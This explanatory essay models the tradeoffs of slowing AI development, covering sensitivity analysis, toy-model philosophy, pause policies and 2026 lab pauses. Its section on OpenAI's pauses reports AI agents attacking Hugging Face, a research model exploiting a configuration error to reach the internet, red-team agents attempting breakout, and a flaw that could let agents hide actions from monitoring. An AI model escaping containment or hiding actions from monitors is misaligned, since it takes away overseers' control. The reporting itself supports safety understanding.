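Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see which of them the result depends on. The simplest kind changes one value at a time. With a background risk of 0.1%, the slow policy leads by 3.9 percentage points in the two-policy example. The table shows its lead after halving or doubling each value, with a minus sign where the fast policy wins:

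| Value changed | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk (0.1% a year) | 9.9 | −6.1 |
| Risk of a fast step (3%) | −7.7 | 22.8 |
| Risk of a slow step (1%) | 7.7 | −3.2 |
| Length of a fast step (5 years) | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Length of a slow step (20 years) | 11.7 | −9.5 |

Four of the five values can reverse the ranking, and a factor of two is small beside the disagreements among forecasters.

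Several values may be wrong at once, so a modeller can also draw all of them at random many times and count how often each policy wins. Suppose the background risk and the safety gained from slower steps vary independently, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on its original value. If each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of that value, the slow policy wins in about 70% of draws. If each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, it wins in about 56%.

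It is a strong assumption that errors in the two risk estimates are independent. If someone who overestimates one danger overestimates the other by the same factor, the errors cancel and the slow policy always wins. The tournament answers about AI and asteroids suggest that people's errors tend to be positively correlated.

Changing a model's equations can matter more than changing its parameter values. In Clancy's model, moving the start of the dangerous period from 15 years away to next year lowers the break-even death risk only from 0.155% to 0.132%. But if the dangerous knowledge is already public, pausing science no longer delays the danger, so faster science is better at any level of risk short of certain death. By contrast, adding the extinction term turned a clear case for faster science into one that depends on the value of the distant future.

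Random draws can't reveal this kind of dependence, because every draw uses the same equations. In the two-policy example, the slow policy does better at every value of the background risk if that risk continues after maturity and we compare both civilisations in year 200. Drawing more values for the background risk in the original model would not show this.

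## What the results can show about real policies

A government or an AI lab that wants to use these models has to make two judgments that no calculation can make for it. It has to decide whether a result about an invented world also holds in the real one, and which part of the model its policy would change. (Calculations without a source are again illustrations.)

### What follows from a toy model

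A modeller can reach some conclusions without data. One is that an argument is consistent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner model, each new technology makes the world more dangerous, yet faster development makes survival more likely. Another is that a result depends on a particular assumption. The go-fast policy's advantage in the ten-step model, for example, depends on maturity ending the background risk. A modeller can also refute a general claim with a single counterexample. The ten-step model with a background risk of 0.2% a year is a counterexample to the claim that extra time always makes people safer, and a model in which protection improves only with calendar time is one to the claim that faster technology always lowers cumulative risk.

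These results don't give the probability of any real-world event. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) explain why some very simple models support stronger conclusions than others. A model of the Sun and one planet ignores the other planets, but it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, a well-tested theory that physicists can use to add the missing planets and correct the orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model embedded. An autonomous toy model has no tested theory behind it. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white residents of a grid move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The grid soon divides into separate areas, even if the residents would have preferred a mixed city.

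A model embedded in a well-tested theory can explain how something actually happens. Schelling's model is autonomous, meaning it is not based on such a theory, so it explains only how segregation could happen. That is still enough to show that segregation need not come from openly racist attitudes. The models of fast and cautious development are also autonomous, because no tested theory connects years of delay or money for safety research with the probability of extinction, even though the survival formula is mathematically sound.

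Reutlinger and colleagues also value autonomous models as starting points for better ones. In one simple model of incomes, people put all their money into every exchange. A later version let them save some of it, and its results fitted real income data more closely. Modellers of existential risk can add realism in the same way, but they have no record of extinctions to check the new version against.

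Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, argues that an economist's model is an imaginary world, not a simplified copy of the real one. To learn about the real world from it, people have to judge that the two are similar enough for the same causes to have the same effects. That judgment is safer if the imaginary world is a credible account of what could have been true. Sugden also says, in a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, that a model's assumptions must fit with one another and with what is known about real causes.

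Schelling's readers could see segregated cities around them, and many knew from experience how it feels to be outnumbered. They needed the model only to show how that feeling could produce segregation. People can also observe some of the supposed causes of existential catastrophe, such as labs racing each other, but nobody has observed the catastrophe itself.

Modellers choose the assumptions that produce their results, and Sugden notes that Schelling built the causes of segregation into his model from the start. But the consequences of an assumption can still surprise the person who made it. Few people would guess that the number of steps doesn't affect which policy wins in the ten-step model, or that population size drops out of Jones's rule for when to stop using AI. The common complaint that modellers get out only what they put in is fairer against Forgan's simulation of tortoises and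 hares, whose results mostly repeated his own assumption.

The objection is also fair when applied to most of the numbers. Sugden points out that an engineer can calculate the strength of a new design because the general theory of such structures is already known. No such theory supports the 65% chance of survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 simulation.

### The same delay under different policies

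"Slowing down" can mean different things. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses the term to include reducing the overall pace of AI progress, shifting effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until people are confident that they are safe. Each of these changes a different part of a model.

Suppose people learn to engineer deadly pathogens in year 10, which creates a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Powerful AI exists from year 20. Launching it successfully would end the danger from pathogens, but launching it at once carries a 20% risk of extinction. Safety work lowers the launch risk by 5% a year before the AI exists and by 20% a year once researchers can study the finished system.

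| Policy | What changes in the example | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Launch in year 20 | 72.4% |
| Slow the whole economy | Everything, including safety work, takes 25% longer, so the launch is in year 25 | 70.6% |
| Halt AI development for five years | AI exists and launches in year 25, while safety work continues at 5% a year | 72.7% |
| Pause between capability and deployment | AI exists in year 20 and launches in year 25 | 79.7% |
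| Spend more on safety | Safety work before year 20 lowers the risk by 6% a year instead of 5% | 75.7% |
| Speed up protective technology | A complete defence against pathogens is ready in year 15 | 76.1% |

Three of these policies each delay the launch by five years. Slowing the whole economy lowers the chance of survival, because it lengthens the period of danger from pathogens without making the AI safer. Halting AI development makes almost no difference, because the benefit of five more years of safety work only slightly exceeds the harm from five more years of danger from pathogens. Waiting to launch the AI after it exists raises the chance of survival by more than 7 percentage points.

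A result about economic growth can't settle an argument about an AI pause, and showing that labs should wait before deploying a finished system doesn't show that the world should grow more slowly. Extra safety spending and a defence against pathogens reduce risk without delaying anything, so an argument that delay is dangerous doesn't count against them.

The pause before deployment does best partly because the example treats an AI system as harmless until it is deployed. If keeping the finished system during the pause adds a risk of 2% a year, the chance of survival falls to 72.1%, slightly lower than with no pause.

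### What the example leaves out

Everyone in this example obeys the policy, but a real halt may leave other developers free to continue. Suppose a less careful developer might launch a system in year 20, with a 40% risk of extinction. If the chance of such a launch is above 1.5%, the five-year halt does more harm than good. The pause before deployment is still worthwhile unless the chance is above 29%. Enforcement could make such a launch less likely, but the example doesn't include the cost of enforcement or the chance that it fails.

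A halt may also keep safety researchers from working with newer models. If this slows their progress during the halt from 5% a year to less than about 4.6%, the halt again makes survival less likely.

Computing power may accumulate during a pause. Suppose a lab needs a fixed amount of computation to build powerful AI, its computing power doubles every year, and it would finish in three years without a pause. If it stops for the first year but keeps adding chips at the same rate, it finishes only about two months late, doing three years' work in just over two. In Gan's model, catching up like this lowers the risk, but only because working faster adds no danger of its own.

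Political lock-in can make a temporary policy permanent. If the five-year halt never ended and nobody found a defence against pathogens, extinction would eventually be certain. Fast development can also cause lock-in if companies and governments come to depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it.

The survival score also doesn't count any disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose that for every pathogen that would cause extinction, twenty others would each kill a tenth of humanity. Five more years of exposure would then bring one of these lesser pandemics on average, but the percentages in the table would stay the same.

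### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that his timing models assume someone can set the launch date, although nobody has that much control over it. He lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Some possible harms of a pause involve work moving elsewhere. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and parties to a treaty might cheat. If the pause exempted national security, AI development might move into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Other harms are political. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Badly designed rules could replace real safety work with paperwork. A campaign for a pause could also convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race.

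Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that the powers needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause might cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over limited resources.

In a model, leakage would raise the launch risk, paperwork would lower the rate of safety progress, and a permanent ban would remove the prize. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects is. He allows that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by winning more money for safety work.

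He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads amount to only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but is also more likely to outlast its purpose. An international ban with strict verification might reduce the danger of militarisation, though a permanent one would stop AI development everywhere. He also sees room for limited deals. For instance, if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

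Grace thinks people who worry about AI have too easily dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She has no strong view on whether anyone should try, but says the first guess should be a strong "probably". She objects that AI safety researchers accept enormous difficulties in making superintelligence safe, but reject slowing AI because coordination would be difficult.

Grace lists valuable technologies whose development or use people have apparently held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning, to show that economic pressure doesn't make every technology inevitable. Coordination doesn't always require a world government. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, for example, organised their own moratorium and then agreed on guidelines. Grace also suspects that people tend to treat any pressure as unlimited, so that a rule with one loophole seems worthless.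 But the size of the leak matters. In the example above, a leak that happens 10% of the time would ruin the five-year halt but not the pause before deployment.

One of Grace's examples also supports Bostrom's worry. She says that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it killed 500,000 people every year. The ban shows that restraint can last for decades, but it held back a protective technology. Researchers could study many such cases to estimate how often temporary bans persist and how much work moves elsewhere. They would have better evidence for those estimates than anyone has for the risk of launching superintelligence.

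### The pauses and proposals of 2026

Several AI developers slowed some of their work in 2026 or called for slower progress. Each case affects a different part of the models:

| Event or proposal | What it is meant to change | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Risk per step | Flaws that OpenAI found and fixed, but not the remaining risk |
| Anthropic's delay from November | Date of the next step and safety progress rate | Staff moved and flaws fixed, but not safety progress |
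| The "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Speed of development | Model ability at one lab, but not risk |
| Amodei's waiting periods | Time per step | No effect on speed or risk so far |

OpenAI's pauses followed an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks in August, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI prioritized moving safety work into secure environments, which limits the problem of researchers losing access. It estimated that its new monitoring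 increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by 20%.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on October 1. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

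OpenAI's pauses were too short for the delay itself to matter much to humanity's survival. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a two-week delay adds about a 1 in 26,000 chance of catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile for survival if it lowers the risk from the company's work by more than this. The delay is more serious by Bostrom's person-affecting standard, because about 2.4 million people would die if it postponed life-saving superintelligence by the full two weeks. Nobody can compare either figure with the benefit, because the number of flaws OpenAI fixed doesn't show how much danger remains.

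*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay.

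If Anthropic has a lead, this resembles Bostrom's developer using its lead to take precautions. The transfer of staff is as important as the delay because it could raise the rate of safety progress even after training resumes. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, so the length of the delay depends on evidence about security.

The other proposals concern the whole industry. In an open letter, employees of frontier labs called for "pacing the frontier". Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that no formal agreement to slow down existed. Pacing could mean slowing all AI progress, or delaying each advance until its safeguards are ready. A model needs a different setting for each, and supporters of the slogan may disagree about which they want.

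To regulate the speed of AI development, people need to measure it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Chinese version of UA.News' article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Even if labs calculated it the same way, perplexity would measure a model's ability rather than the danger it poses.

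An agreement between competing labs to slow down together could also count as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down. He has a financial interest in fast development because Nvidia sells the equipment for new models. The labs may have a financial interest in slowing down, since each new generation of models costs more to build.

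Amodei wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build ever more capable successors without people. UA.News describes an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, with limited exceptions for safety work. Amodei would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability, set by a regulator, without matching safeguards.

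Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. If each new generation of models has to wait 60 to 90 days, and each wait delays progress by its full length, it takes four to six generations to gain one year. The waits may delay progress by less than that, because researchers can continue to use the previous model.

How much that time is worth depends on how fast safety work proceeds. If the work lowers the launch risk by 5% a year, two extra years of it remove about a tenth of the risk. In one version of Bostrom's multiphase model, safety work removes almost half of the risk in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives. Amodei's waiting periods would begin when researchers can first study each new model, which is when Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive. A lab could test this by recording how many serious flaws its safety teams find in each week of the wait. A count that stayed high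 to the end would be a reason to extend the wait, but if it fell, the lab wouldn't know whether the model was safe or the remaining flaws were harder to find.
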